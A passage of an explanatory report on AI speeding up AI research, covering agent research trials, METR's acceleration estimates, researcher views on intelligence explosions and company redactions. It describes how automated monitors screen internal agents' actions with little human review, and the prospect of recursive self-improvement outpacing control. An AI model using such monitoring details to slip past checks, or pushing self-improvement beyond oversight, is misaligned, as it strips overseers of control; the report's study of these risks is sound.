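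Agents did worse when people had to judge the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering alone, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

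Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on work that departs from their own approach, though they are also the people best able to notice its flaws. Together, the two tests suggest that agents can do excellent research when a computer can score the result, as with the self-rewriting programs, but are much less reliable when a person has to judge whether a finding is true and worth having.

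### Reviewing the work and allocating compute

People now write less code but have far more of it to check, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change first. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

AI does nearly all the supervision of AI agents at Anthropic, and people see very little of what the agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

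People still decide how to use the chips. During one week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety work. OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra from 7 August, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction therefore barely reduced the total amount of training, though it may have slowed work on the most dangerous system.

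### Whether research is going faster

These changes could leave the pace of progress largely unchanged if the work that AI speeds up isn't what limits research. A September 2026 Anthropic system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

A small team from METR examined this question at Anthropic from August to October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

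The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes an extra year of progress, at the old pace, each year. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that extra year, it has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was, just short of twofold. METR also had results from models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a METR trial with early 2025 models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. In a later survey of technical workers by METR (2026),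 METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, probably because they knew of such results. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Yet a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work and doesn't help with the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish. By Amdahl's law the whole then goes

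1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. If the employees are exaggerating, AI would have to help with more than half of the work to produce the same result.

Sceptics can explain much of the acceleration without a feedback loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's report, Todd suggested explanations for an earlier jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had been behind its rivals and may have caught up, or it may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, as one would expect if part of the gain came from catching up.

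The public version of METR's report centres on a benchmark index of tasks with easily checked answers, which may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress in the years METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but a doubling is much less certain. The growth models in the previous section don't settle whether a loop of this strength could sustain itself.

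The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by what he calls a naive extrapolation from the same report, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He notes that METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Interviewees also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Full autonomy would require AI to take over the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found it lacked, and rising benchmark scores don't establish when that will happen.

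### How researchers assess the danger

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would go from assisting with AI development to doing it by themselves, but not on how soon or on what would follow. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than company researchers, who see the newest systems earlier but also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

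In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they warned that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable in the coming years. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. OpenAI claims that its research intern can handle tasks lasting a few days.

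Pachocki also wrote an essay about the dangers of faster progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it continues to work towards an automated researcher.

Anthropic has set thresholds for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as well.

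Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Of the 17 researchers Field and colleagues asked, 11 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. Anthropic had not released the most recent models in METR's analysis. It could also redact anything it considered confidential, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.
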